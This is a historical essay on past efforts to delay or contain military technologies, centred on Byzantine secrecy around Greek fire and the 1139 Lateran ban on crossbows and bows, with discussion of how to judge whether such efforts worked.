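# Historical attempts to delay or contain dangerous military technologies, from Greek fire to the machine gun

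## What it means to delay or contain a weapon

Delaying or containing a military technology means keeping a dangerous weapon out of other hands, or out of war altogether. Governments, churches and inventors have tried to do this for more than a thousand years, with very mixed results. The Byzantine Empire, the eastern Roman state centred on Constantinople, sprayed enemy ships with a burning liquid known as Greek fire from about 673 until at least the 1180s, according to *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* (Charles, 2026). Historians know of no rival that reproduced the whole apparatus. By contrast, Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor working in England, built the first automatic machine gun in 1883 and offered it to foreign governments as well as to Britain. Armies around the world had adopted it within nearly twenty years of its first demonstrations,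 according to the Museum of Technology's *Hiram Maxim*. That somewhat overstates the reach of Maxim's own gun, because France and Austria-Hungary entered the First World War with domestic designs (1914-1918-online, *Machine Gun*, 2015).

The Byzantines wanted to keep Greek fire to themselves and Maxim wanted to sell his machine gun, so these two outcomes are easy to explain. Most cases are harder to interpret, because the weapon spreads despite an attempt to hold it back, and it is unclear whether the attempt delayed that spread by fifty years, five years or not at all.

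Containment means keeping a weapon within a chosen group of holders, or out of use altogether, for a meaningful time. Delay is a smaller achievement, in which the weapon only arrives or spreads later than it otherwise would have. Containment is fairly easy to check in principle, by looking for the weapon outside the chosen group or in use. Delay is harder to check because it requires a comparison with a history that did not happen. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, cut Britain off from American nuclear work, even though a British group had worked on the first bombs at Los Alamos. Britain built a bomb anyway, to a slightly different design, as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, so the Act failed as containment. Whether it delayed the British bomb depends on how fast Britain would have moved with American help, which nobody can observe.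 This counterfactual problem affects nearly every case in which a weapon eventually spread.

### The four means and the five questions

Those who have tried to hold weapons back have relied on four means, alone or in combination:

- Secrecy: hiding how a weapon is made or used, as the Byzantines did with Greek fire.
- Denial: refusing others the weapon, its parts or its materials, through export bans, blockades or licences. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 1985, restricts exports of technology for making chemical and biological weapons, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey that reaches back to antiquity.
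- Use ban: a rule against employing a weapon in war, which may leave possession untouched. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians.
- Relinquishment: a state's decision to limit or give up a weapon that it could make itself. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603, let gun-making dwindle under state licence.

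Real policies mix these means. The tenth-century emperor Constantine VII combined denial and secrecy when he instructed his successors neither to send Greek fire to other nations nor to teach them how to make it. The distinctions still matter because each means leaves a different situation when it fails. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, a use ban, would cease to bind them if another nation broke it. Such a condition is credible only if a state keeps gas or the ability to make it. A use ban of that kind can therefore collapse within days, while a state that has relinquished a weapon has to rebuild its workshops before it can use the weapon again.

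Five questions apply to every case: who held the weapon back, from whom, by what means, for how long, and what ended the effort? The holder is the party that has and controls the weapon, and the target is the party meant to go without it. The Lateran decree, for example, protected only Christians, so shooting a Muslim soldier with a crossbow did not breach it. Scharre and Lamberth treat success as a spectrum and count agreements that restrained states for a period before technology or politics changed. By that standard, an effort that eventually broke down may still have worked for most of its life. An effort can end because of a leak or a rival supplier, but the holder can also lose the weapon without either. Charles suggests that the Byzantines either forgot how to project their fire or lost control of the oil that fed it.

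### Why slow spread does not prove containment

A weapon that takes forty years to spread from one country to the next may have been held back, but many useful inventions have arrived late without anyone obstructing them. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas points out that people had been weaving for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device for carrying thread across a loom, appeared in 1733. He also cites mechanised sawmills in England, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

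A weapon can spread slowly even when no one is trying to restrain it. Maxim had every reason to sell his machine gun quickly, but a Chinese buyer turned it down because it used too many bullets, and many armies hesitated until smokeless, high-velocity cartridges made it deadlier and easier to conceal. A historian who looked only at the dates of adoption might mistake this delay for the effect of an embargo.

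The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for such lags in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that to use a new weapon well, a state needs the money and industry to buy or build it and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. His adoption-capacity theory predicts that a weapon spreads slowly and to few states when it is expensive or demands large changes in organisation, or both.

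Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a lot of a military organisation. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises the book's argument that the practice of carrier warfare lagged behind the spread of the ships after 1945, and that most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. No treaty or embargo is needed to explain why so few navies operate carriers. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but, according to Horowitz, require comparatively little of a military organisation, and many states that could afford them chose to rely on an alliance with the United States. Suicide bombing requires a great deal of an organisation. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both old and previously successful, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

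Horowitz's theory is hard to test. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, object that he measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, and argue that size would be a better measure. If they are right, the fit between the theory and the bombing cases may be partly coincidental. The objection matters less if the theory is used only to list other explanations to rule out before crediting a ban with containing a weapon. The target of the ban may have been unable to afford the weapon or keep it supplied with ammunition, or its officers may have had to reorganise the army to use it.

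Sometimes the target could have done all of this but preferred something else. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, borrows the medievalist Lynn White's idea that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States, separated by water from the European continent, built strategic bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters to compete for control of the air over nearby battlefields. The shortage of heavy bombers on the continent was therefore at least largely a choice.

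### Tacit knowledge

Weapons also spread slowly when making them depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from a captured device or a written recipe. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the concept in mid-twentieth-century Britain, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would let a beginner ride one.

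Scholars of weapons have studied the role of tacit knowledge most closely in the case of the atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that this knowledge is crucial to making the bomb. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes the Soviet effort. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test. Although the Soviet designers who set out to copy it had excellent physicists and Stalin's highest priority, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original.

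Lack of skill explains only part of those four years, because a country devastated by war also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium. A second American laboratory, Livermore, founded in 1952, offers a somewhat cleaner comparison. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, as Dennis relates, and one explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Secrecy, embargo and poverty played no part in these failures. But the Livermore team was trying to build weapons quite unlike the Los Alamos ones, with new materials and techniques, so the tests probably failed both because the designs were new and because the designers were inexperienced.

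Tacit knowledge makes it hard to judge how well secrecy worked. A holder may guard its documents badly and still keep its lead for years, because anyone who steals them has to learn the craft, and later observers may wrongly credit the secrecy. This protection tends to weaken as makers build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first worked in a laboratory only if one technician there had "golden hands"; laboratories now buy a machine for it. In his view, a lack of tacit knowledge makes early failures more common, raises the cost and lengthens the work, but is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, so it delays weapons and only rarely contains them.

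Reliance on tacit knowledge can also work against a weapon's holder. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a weapon's designers die without training successors, the weapon becomes in a qualified sense uninvented, and anyone who wants it back must go through something like the original invention again. They concede that people willing to take short cuts might still put together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling materials and institutions.

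### The selection problem

The known attempts to delay or contain weapons are a biased sample. A weapon that someone completely suppressed before anyone used it may leave no trace, while a ban that failed publicly becomes well known. The papal ban on the crossbow is the standard example of a futile weapons ban, and Scharre and Lamberth agree that it failed totally. Proposed weapons that nobody built are more likely to become, in Maas's phrase, "obscure footnotes". Few people remember that the physicist Edward Teller drew up plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that states abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has occurred.

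The same bias affects the successes. Roland calls Greek fire "the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world", and he may be right about the weapons we know of. But the Byzantines hid only the recipe and technique, and used the weapon openly against enemy fleets. If a state had also hidden a weapon's existence and then lost the weapon, historians would not know about it.

Maas complains that people explain restraint away after the fact by supposing that the abandoned technology would never have worked, and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it. He has a point, though he also allows that cost or apparent unworkability was sometimes the real reason. Because the famous cases are a selective sample, they can't establish an overall success rate, even a low one. But that selection problem doesn't justify assuming that there were many successes we don't know about.

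### What would show that an effort caused a delay

Showing that a weapon was delayed first requires evidence that somebody was restrained, and a written rule is not enough. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code, forbid warriors to strike with barbed, poisoned or fire-tipped weapons, but the text doesn't show whether they obeyed. People seldom forbid what nobody does, and Torkel Brekke, a historian of the ethics of war in Asia, told Scharre and Lamberth that clear norms of this kind most probably point to contested practices.

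The target must also have wanted the weapon. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies, uses a strict version of this test. It requires that an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not directly fall on that actor. The project records how much value the actor gave up and what caused the refusal. This test suits relinquishment better than denial, because in denial the holder of the weapon makes the decision and the target's scruples don't matter. For denial, the useful evidence of demand is letters asking to buy, bribes, spies, smuggling and inflated prices. There should also be signs that the target could have used the weapon, such as competent handling of similar arms.

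Comparing two states of similar wealth and with similar enemies, one under an embargo and the other free to buy, gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the embargoed state acquires the weapon twenty years after the other, the embargo may account for most of those years. Such pairs are rare, and a state under embargo usually differs from its neighbours in other ways too, often by being poorer. Where no good pair exists, timing can help. If a weapon spreads soon after a ban lapses or a secret leaks, the barrier was probably delaying it. If another thirty years pass without a change, the cause was more likely money, skill or lack of interest. Records from the target's side, such as a refused order or a workshop's failed copy, are better evidence than the holder's own account, because a government that guards a weapon has reason to exaggerate how well it does so.

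## Greek fire, 670s to 1204: a weapon kept secret by one state

For about five centuries the Byzantine emperors tried to keep Greek fire from everyone else, above all from the Arab caliphate, whose fleets threatened Constantinople in the 670s and again in 717–718. The early ninth-century chronicler Theophanes credited the weapon to Kallinikos, an architect who had fled to the empire from Heliopolis in Arab-ruled Syria. Theophanes wrote that Kallinikos's "naval fire" burned the Arab ships and their crews.

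Theophanes' dates don't quite fit together. He mentions Byzantine warships carrying siphons, the tubes that threw the fire, under the year 671/2, but doesn't mention Kallinikos until the following year's entry. Suszczenia (2023) sets out the possible reasons in *Alternatywna broń ogniowa epoki bizantyńskiej*, a Polish study of Byzantine fire weapons. Theophanes may have overlooked his earlier entry, since another chronicler, Michael the Syrian, puts the invention in 671/2. Or the historian of chemistry James Partington may have been right that scholars and craftsmen in Constantinople had already developed the weapon and Kallinikos only improved it. In that case, the emperors were guarding the craft of a whole group of people rather than one inventor's recipe.

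### The liquid

The Byzantines called the substance sea fire, liquid fire or Roman fire. Western European crusaders later called it "Greek fire", but they used that name for almost any incendiary, so a Western report of "Greek fire" is poor evidence that anyone used the Byzantine weapon.

No complete Byzantine recipe survives. Kokoszko and Leszka, in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, reject the theory that the main ingredient was saltpetre, which would have made Greek fire a forerunner of gunpowder. Many scholars once accepted this theory because witnesses had described thunder and thick smoke, and because the flame travelled some distance from the tube. Kokoszko and Leszka object that nothing shows saltpetre had reached Europe or the Near East before the thirteenth century, and that saltpetre mixtures behave quite differently from the liquid Byzantine writers described. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek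 fire’ revisited*, is equally firm that the weapon had no connection with explosives.

Other scholars proposed quicklime, which heats up violently when it touches water, which would explain why water could not put the fire out. But a quicklime mixture needs water to ignite, and the emperor Leo VI's military handbook, written around 900, describes sailors pouring the fire directly onto enemy decks and throwing it in pots. The pouring is weaker evidence against quicklime than the pots, because decks were often wet. Experiments have also found that quicklime reacts too feebly in the open sea to do much damage. Chemists also tried calcium phosphide, which gives off a self-igniting gas in water, but could not reproduce the effects in the historical accounts.

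Most historians now agree that Greek fire was made from petroleum. Crude oil seeped to the surface on the north-eastern coast of the Black Sea, and the emperor Constantine VII listed sources there and in the Caucasus. One Byzantine name for the weapon, "Median fire", also suggests petroleum, because the historian Procopius had earlier recorded "Median oil" as a name for naphtha, a light crude oil. The makers probably added resin to thicken the oil and make it cling, since a military treatise of the 960s or later mentions "sticky fire".

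Even choosing the oil may have taken some skill. John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, and Maurice Byrne argued in 1977 that the Byzantines must have learned to collect it quickly, before its most flammable part evaporated and left a thick residue that was hard to light.

Burning petroleum was already a weapon more than a century before Kallinikos. When the Byzantines besieged Petra, on the eastern Black Sea coast, in 550–551, the defenders threw pots of sulphur, pitch and naphtha at the siege engines. Greek fire was new in being sprayed from a ship, so a rival who learned that it contained petroleum would have learned rather little.

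### The apparatus

Haldon and Byrne also proposed a design for the sprayer, the starting point for most later discussion. In their design, the crew heated the oil over a brazier in an airtight bronze tank while a pump raised the pressure. When the pressure was high enough, an operator opened a valve and the oil rushed out through a swivelling, bronze-covered nozzle, where a flame at the mouth lit it. Iron shields protected the men from the heat. The usual carrier was a dromon, a type of Byzantine war galley, with the sprayer at its bow. The operators were specialists with their own title.

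The evidence that the crew heated the oil first is thin. It comes from two texts, neither by a Byzantine author. A Latin manuscript in Wolfenbüttel describes a copper vessel over a furnace at the front of a ship and a bronze tube for squirting the contents. An Icelandic saga about the Viking traveller Yngvar describes men working bellows at a furnace, after which fire flew from a brass tube. The Greek scholar Theodoros Korres doubted that there was a pump. He thought catapults threw clay pots of the burning liquid, which he agreed was mainly petroleum.

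In 2002 Haldon helped to build a working siphon for a television programme, using materials and methods that the Byzantines could have used. Suszczenia reports that the builders gave up preheating the mixture because it leaked through porous metal at weak points when hot, the vapour could have caught fire near the open flame, and the tank might have exploded. Their final version sprayed crude oil mixed with wood resin, and the flame exceeded 1,000 °C and reached about 15 metres. World History Encyclopedia gives the range as 10 to 15 metres and dates the replica to 2006, but that is the year Haldon published his results.

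The test showed that medieval materials were good enough for a device that threw burning oil from a tube, but it could not establish that the Byzantines had built theirs the same way. Haldon conceded that the Greek word he had read as "preheater" might refer to the small igniting flame under the nozzle.

Suszczenia suggests that historians have combined two different machines. In 424 BC, during the Peloponnesian War, besiegers at Delium blew air through a long hollow beam into a cauldron of burning coals, sulphur and pitch, which sent a sheet of flame over the defenders' wall. Engineers remembered the device, and a Byzantine author described a version of it in the tenth century. The saga's bellows, furnace and tube would fit this device quite well. If the Byzantines used both machines, some of the fire that foreigners saw coming from tubes was no secret, because anyone who could read the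 ancient authors could have built the older one. Suszczenia admits that the theory is speculative, and no source clearly places the older device aboard a Byzantine ship.

### How the emperors guarded it

*The Technological Fix* (Roland, 1995) describes two main precautions. The first was central manufacture. The emperor kept the formula in a single arsenal, where he could oversee access to it, and Roland compares this to the way Coca-Cola protects its recipe. The second was a division of knowledge. Some people knew how to mix the liquid, while others built the ships, made the cauldrons or operated the weapon in battle. According to Roland, only the emperor and one other family knew the whole system, and they never left the capital. A captured ship's crew could therefore have revealed how to fire the weapon but not how to make the liquid.

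The evidence for these precautions is uneven. In the book of advice he wrote for his son Romanos, Constantine VII stated plainly that the fire was to be made only for Christians and only in the imperial city. The story that the descendants of Kallinikos kept the secret comes from George Kedrenos, an eleventh-century chronicler who claimed they still held it in his own time, but modern scholars find this implausible. It is reasonable to infer that different people knew different parts, partly because a weapon with so many components would have needed separate trades in any case. Much of this division of knowledge may therefore have arisen without any effort by the emperors.

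Constantine added a religious threat. He told Romanos that an angel had revealed the fire to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, which dated its origin to more than three centuries before Kallinikos. He also told a story in which an official took a bribe to give foreigners some of the fire, and a flame from heaven struck him down as he entered a church. True or not, the story suggests that foreigners were willing to pay for the weapon and that the emperors did not trust locks alone to protect it.

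### What the Bulgars captured

The largest known leak came in November 812, when the Bulgar khan Krum took Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea, and found 36 brass siphons and a considerable quantity of the liquid. Some accounts place the find at the nearby town of Debeltos or date it to 814. But Kokoszko and Leszka point out that Theophanes recorded it under Mesembria and mentioned Debeltos only in passing. His chronicle ends in 813, which rules out the later date.

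The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov has argued, cautiously, that this haul gave the Bulgars the secret. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree for four reasons:

- The siphons came from warships and were probably too cumbersome to use on land, and the Bulgars had no navy.
- No source describes the Bulgars using anything that might be Greek fire until more than 170 years later.
- A crew had to know how hot to make the liquid and at what pressure to open the valve. Modern scholars have struggled with this even when they had the time and money to experiment.
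- The port probably held only finished liquid. By looking at it and smelling it, the Bulgars could have identified the main ingredients but not the proportions, and nothing suggests that anyone who knew how to make it was in the town.

The later episode in the second point was the emperor Basil II's siege of the fortress of Moria, which historians date variously between 986 and 1016. The Bulgarian garrison came out at night with torches, resin and some kind of fire-thrower, and burned the timber core of the wall that the Byzantines had built around them. The fire-throwers could have been small siphons, but Kekaumenos, who tells the story, never mentions Greek fire. At Vidin in 1002–1003, the Bulgarian defenders knew how to put out the fire that Byzantine ships threw at them. They had probably learned this from being attacked with it, which would have taught them nothing about the recipe.

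On balance, Kokoszko and Leszka make the stronger case about Mesembria. But their first reason also makes the Bulgars a weak test of Byzantine secrecy, because a people without a fleet had little use for a ship's weapon and perhaps no reason to spend years learning to make more of the liquid. Nikolov also accepts that the Bulgars had only a limited supply of the ingredients. Their failure to copy the weapon would look much the same whether they couldn't work out the secret or didn't think it was worth the effort.

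It's also unclear how much the Bulgars captured. Kokoszko and Leszka take a siphon to be a pump, but according to Suszczenia the Greek word usually just means a tube. The Bulgars would have learned much less from 36 brass tubes without tanks or valves than from 36 complete machines.

### Whether Arab fleets had an equivalent

The caliphate and its successor states are a much better test. They had large fleets and long experience with petroleum, and they had suffered from Greek fire more than anyone. They also had at least one good opportunity to study it, when an Arab force captured a Byzantine fireship intact in 827. According to one story, Euphemios, a Byzantine officer in Sicily, gave the secret away at about the same time, and some modern scholars accept that the Arabs learned to use the weapon in the 830s. Kokoszko and Leszka call this a supposition. They add that the Arabs would in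 any case have used the weapon far less effectively than the Byzantines, but offer little evidence for that.

Considering the liquid separately from the siphon makes the disagreement easier to follow. The Arabs certainly had a similar liquid. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs employed special troops, the *naffatun*, who wore thick protective suits and threw small copper vessels of burning oil. Al-Tarsusi's twelfth-century treatise for Saladin gives a recipe for *naft* that includes petroleum, sulphur and various resins. This recipe probably owed nothing to the Byzantine formula. People who knew petroleum well could develop a similar liquid on their own, so keeping the formula secret can't have denied the Arabs very much.

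Both sides commonly threw such a liquid in pots. Byzantine manuals recommended launching jars of it from catapults. During the Seventh Crusade, in the mid-thirteenth century, the French nobleman Jean de Joinville saw Muslim forces use what he called Greek fire. He described it flying through the air with a tail as long as a great spear and a noise like thunder, which suggests a missile rather than a jet from a tube.

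The recipes that circulated in western Europe were also for incendiary mixtures only. The *Liber Ignium*, or Book of Fires, a Latin collection attributed to Marcus Graecus, includes a recipe for "Greek fire" in which the user soaks tow, a coarse fibre, in a petroleum mixture and lights it. A reader who followed these instructions would have had a dangerous incendiary but no way to spray it at a ship.

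The real dispute is therefore about whether Arab forces ever reproduced the siphon. The usual view is that they did not, and relied on grenades and catapults instead. The Wolfenbüttel manuscript, which scholars often use to reconstruct the Byzantine machine, is evidence against this view. Its author wrote that the *Saracens*, meaning Muslims, built a furnace at the front of the ship and squirted the fire at their enemies. Historians disagree about the manuscript's date, with Kokoszko and Leszka placing it in the ninth century and Suszczenia in the eleventh. The author made other mistakes and may have confused the two sides, but it is awkward to trust his description of the equipment and dismiss his account of who used it.

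A contributor to *Судан и Большой Ближний Восток*, a collection of studies on Sudan and the Middle East, argues that the Arabs improved their fire weapons and launching machinery with technology from China, citing work by Vassilios Christides, a historian of Arab seafaring. The title of Christides' paper refers to primitive rockets, so this machinery may have had little to do with the Byzantine siphon. The contributor also notes that Haldon's study rests on a detailed analysis of Byzantine sources. That reliance is a reasonable concern, since Byzantine authors had less opportunity to see Arab arsenals and some reason to present the weapon as theirs alone.

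The length of the monopoly depends on which side of this dispute is right. If no Arab fleet ever had working siphons, the emperors contained the weapon for at least five hundred years. If Euphemios gave it away, they kept it from their main rival for about a century and a half. Even then, the leak seems to have done little harm. The emperors most feared an enemy fleet reaching the sea walls of Constantinople with its own Greek fire, and no Arab fleet did.

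### Did the emperors guard it more than they used it?

Roland thinks the emperors took secrecy too far. He starts by asking why the Byzantines kept losing at sea when they had a weapon against which, in his view, there was no known defence. A fleet they sent to retake Carthage in 698 failed. The Arabs took Crete in 826 and Sicily in 827, and in 829 raiders from Crete destroyed a Byzantine fleet off Thasos, in the northern Aegean.

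Roland argues that the emperors gave Greek fire only to the squadron that protected the capital. They also had an imperial navy that patrolled the main sea routes and local fleets that the provinces paid for. The Arabs might have obtained the weapon if the imperial navy carried it, and the powerful families who controlled the provinces might have used it against the emperor if the local fleets had it. Roland believes the emperors eventually lost the secret themselves, perhaps as early as the tenth century.

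Two civil wars support the claim that the provincial fleets did not carry Greek fire. In 727 the provincial fleets rebelled, and in 821–823 a rebel general, Thomas the Slav, attacked Constantinople with a large force. Both times the central fleet used Greek fire and the rebels lost. If the provincial fleets had carried the weapon, the rebels could presumably have used it too.

But the places where the weapon turned up contradict the rest of the claim about the capital. Mesembria was a provincial port, and Kokoszko and Leszka think that its 36 siphons belonged to imperial warships stationed there, the navy that Roland says did not have the weapon. In 971 Byzantine fireships blockaded the Danube while the emperor John Tzimiskes besieged an army of the Rus, the rulers and warriors of Kiev, in Dorostolon. Some thirty years later, ships threw fire at Vidin, also on the Danube.

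An official list for a long-distance expedition against Crete in the tenth century is even harder to reconcile with Roland's view. According to Suszczenia, it provides for two or three siphons per ship: three on each of 20 dromons, 24 shared among eight ships of another class and 80 among 40 smaller warships. The total is 164 siphons.

Suszczenia himself doubts this number. The oil came from distant places and must have been expensive, so he suspects that some of these siphons were the old bellows machine. He also notes that the Byzantine princess Anna Komnene mentions fire "wasted" in a battle of 1099, a complaint that ancient and Byzantine writers rarely make about ordinary ammunition. This suggests a milder version of Roland's thesis, in which the emperors rationed a scarce liquid but did not confine it to the capital.

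A fleet could have Greek fire and still lose badly, so the naval defeats do not prove that the fleets lacked it. The weapon had a range of about 15 metres, and crews needed a calm sea and a favourable wind to use it safely. Muslim captains learned to keep their distance and covered their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. The naval historian John Pryor doubts that Greek fire was ever a "ship-killer" comparable to the ram of ancient galleys.

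Leo VI even widened its use. He claimed to have invented a hand-held siphon, and the later emperor Nikephoros II recommended that field armies carry it to break up enemy formations. Haldon and Byrne suspect that it was a simple syringe that squirted unlit liquid and irritants, although the illustrations in one tenth-century manual show flames coming out. Either way, rulers intent on keeping the weapon inside the capital are unlikely to have advised soldiers to carry even a lesser version into battle on land.

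Roland's date for the loss of the secret is too early. In 941 the Byzantines burned a much larger Rus fleet that had come to attack Constantinople, using siphons mounted at the bow, amidships and at the stern. They used the fire against another Rus fleet in 1043. Open Forum's *The mystery of Greek fire* describes a battle near Rhodes in 1099. According to Anna Komnene, the fire poured from the gilded mouths of lions and other beasts on the bows of the Byzantine ships, to frighten a fleet from Pisa.

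Roland's tenth-century date for the loss of Greek fire is very unlikely to be right, because sources report the weapon in the fights of 971, 1043 and 1099, and there is also evidence for its use in the 1180s. One possible objection is that the later sources used the name for something cruder. Anna's account of a siege in 1108 gives this some support, because the defenders of Dyrrhachium blew pine resin and sulphur through reeds and lit it at the tip, and she doesn't mention petroleum. But soldiers fighting in a siege tunnel or on a wall may have needed a smaller weapon. She describes the fire at Rhodes differently, as something the beasts seemed to vomit, which suggests a heavy liquid.

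Roland may still be right that the weapon's reputation mattered as much as the weapon. He thinks the memory of the two sieges kept Muslim fleets away from Constantinople long after the emperors had lost the secret. The chronicler Leo the Deacon gives slight evidence for such a memory. Leo writes that the Rus at Dorostolon in 971 were terrified of the fireships because they remembered what had happened thirty years earlier. But those fireships were on the river in front of them, and no one has found a way to tell how much the reputation alone would have frightened the Arabs.

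### The loss of the weapon

Secrecy had drawbacks for the emperors even if they used the weapon more freely than Roland allows. Only a few people in one city knew the process, and much of their knowledge was tacit, so it could always be lost if they died or stopped working. Nobody outside the capital could restart production. Roland adds that the emperors relied on Greek fire as a cheap substitute for a large navy, and so let the navy shrink in peacetime.

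In 1203 the army of the Fourth Crusade arrived by sea and attacked Constantinople. The defenders sent improvised fireships against the Crusader fleet, but no account mentions siphons or liquid fire. The Crusaders took the city the next year and, as Roland notes, found no trace of the weapon. Southern Cross University says the recipe was lost only when the empire fell in 1453, but there is no firm evidence that the Byzantines used the siphon after 1204.

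Charles suggests that Greek fire was absent because the Byzantines had lost the skill or the oil it required. Other historians suggest that they may no longer have had a fleet to carry it. Kokoszko and Leszka emphasize the fleet's decline most, though they also think that the supply of ingredients had been shrinking and that the secret may have been forgotten by then.

The decline of the fleet best fits the timing of the weapon's disappearance. The empire let its armed forces run down in the twenty years or so before the Crusaders came, and the last evidence for the weapon dates from about the start of that period. If the secret had been lost in the tenth century, the weapon could not have been used in later battles, and a shortage of oil alone would not explain why the defenders had to improvise ordinary fireships. The other losses would have followed quickly once the fleet had gone, because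 the empire would have had no reason to keep buying oil from the Black Sea, and the specialists would then have had nothing to make and nobody to train.

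## Medieval bans on weapons and their materials: the crossbow, arms for Muslim states, and Chinese saltpetre

The Byzantine emperors could guard Greek fire because they controlled the place where it was made. Other medieval rulers found it harder to restrict weapons, because many workshops already made them or independent merchants sold the materials, so they used laws instead. The Catholic Church banned bows and crossbows in wars between Christians and, separately, forbade Christians to sell arms, iron and ship timber to Muslims. China's Song dynasty (960–1279) tried to stop saltpetre and sulphur, two of the three ingredients of gunpowder, from crossing its northern border.

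### What canon 29 forbade

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II held a council of at least five hundred churchmen in the Lateran basilica in Rome, which issued thirty canons, or rules of church law. The twenty-ninth, a single sentence, forbids the use of "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" against "Christians and Catholics", in the translation reproduced in Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Second Lateran Council*. The penalty was anathema, a solemn form of excommunication.

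The bishops condemned ordinary archery in the same sentence as the crossbow, and neither weapon was new, although popular histories often describe the ban as one on a frightening new invention, the crossbow. Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the ban, dates the bow to the Palaeolithic and the crossbow's return to European warfare to the early eleventh century.

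Churchmen had already treated archers differently from other soldiers. In 1076 a synod at Winchester set penances for soldiers who had fought in a local conflict. A soldier had to do a year of penance if he had killed a man, and forty days if he had wounded someone whose fate he did not know. Archers, presumably because they seldom knew whom they had hit, had to do three periods of forty days, probably over three successive Lents.

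No record of the debates of 1139 survives, so historians infer the purpose of the ban from its wording and the canons around it. The priest and translator Schroeder, whose notes appear in Fordham University's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, translated the Latin as "slingers and archers". This is possible, since *ballistarius* could refer to men who worked several kinds of throwing weapon. Schroeder thought the bishops meant a kind of tournament in which men shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager. That is much less plausible, because canon 14 of the same council bans tournaments by name and sets a different penalty, the loss of a church burial. The ban also applied only to use against Christians, which would be an odd limit for a rule about a dangerous sport.

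Some historians think the real target of the 1139 ban was mercenaries, who often fought with bows and crossbows and turned to robbery when nobody was paying them. Marek rejects this because the bishops of 1139 never mentioned mercenaries. When the Church did condemn them forty years later, at the Third Lateran Council, it listed the bands by name.

Marek himself thinks the bishops mainly wanted to limit war itself, and a ban on shooting at fellow Christians fits well with the other canons. Canon 11 protected priests, merchants, peasants and their animals at all times. Canon 12 forbade fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning and during several long religious seasons, and canon 18 condemned arson.

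Church lawyers later generally allowed Christians to shoot at heretics and non-Christians, but they disagreed about whether the ban covered just wars between Christians, meaning wars that a lawful ruler fought to restore a right or repel an attacker. A few commentators, including Richard the Englishman and Damasus, took the canon literally and said it did. Most early commentators thought that any weapon was lawful in a just war. The thirteenth-century cardinal Henry of Susa (Hostiensis) agreed with them, and added that a pope could tolerate especially deadly weapons without guilt as long as he did not directly order their use.

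These lawyers wrote decades after the council, so they are better evidence of what became of the ban than of what the bishops intended. The exception for just wars removed most of the ban's force, because few rulers believed their own wars were unjust. The lawyer Huguccio weakened it further by holding that the anathema took effect only when a judge pronounced it, so a crossbowman had little to fear unless a church court took up his case.

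### Whether anyone obeyed

Several accounts trace the ban to Pope Urban II. Marek writes that a Lateran synod of 1097 forbade the use of crossbows against Christians and that the council of 1139 extended this to bows, but he gives no source. Schroeder cites the synod's seventh canon, taking it from a standard history of the councils. The introduction to the translation at Documenta Catholica Omnia traces many of the 1139 canons to earlier popes, but it attributes only canons 3, 21 and 22 to Urban. An earlier ban is possible but poorly supported, and if Schroeder was right about its purpose, it concerned shooting contests.

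The best-known claim that a ruler obeyed the ban concerns Conrad III of Germany, who supposedly kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years. Modern versions of the story cite no decree or chronicle. Conrad died in 1152, exactly thirteen years after the council, so someone may have inferred the figure from the length of his reign. If he had banned only the crossbow, he would have followed half of the canon. Magna Carta is sometimes cited as an English crossbow ban, but in 1215 it called for the expulsion of foreign soldiers.

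A better argument that the canon was obeyed comes from the chronicler William the Breton, who wrote that the French had hardly used the crossbow until Richard the Lionheart spread it in France from about 1185. If so, French commanders might have followed the canon for some forty-six years. But William was chaplain to the French king Philip Augustus, Richard's enemy, and had a motive to blame Richard for the weapon. His remark also doesn't cover archers, the canon's other target, whom European armies kept employing throughout. At most, the canon may have slowed the spread of the crossbow in France, and no known order from a French commander shows that it did.

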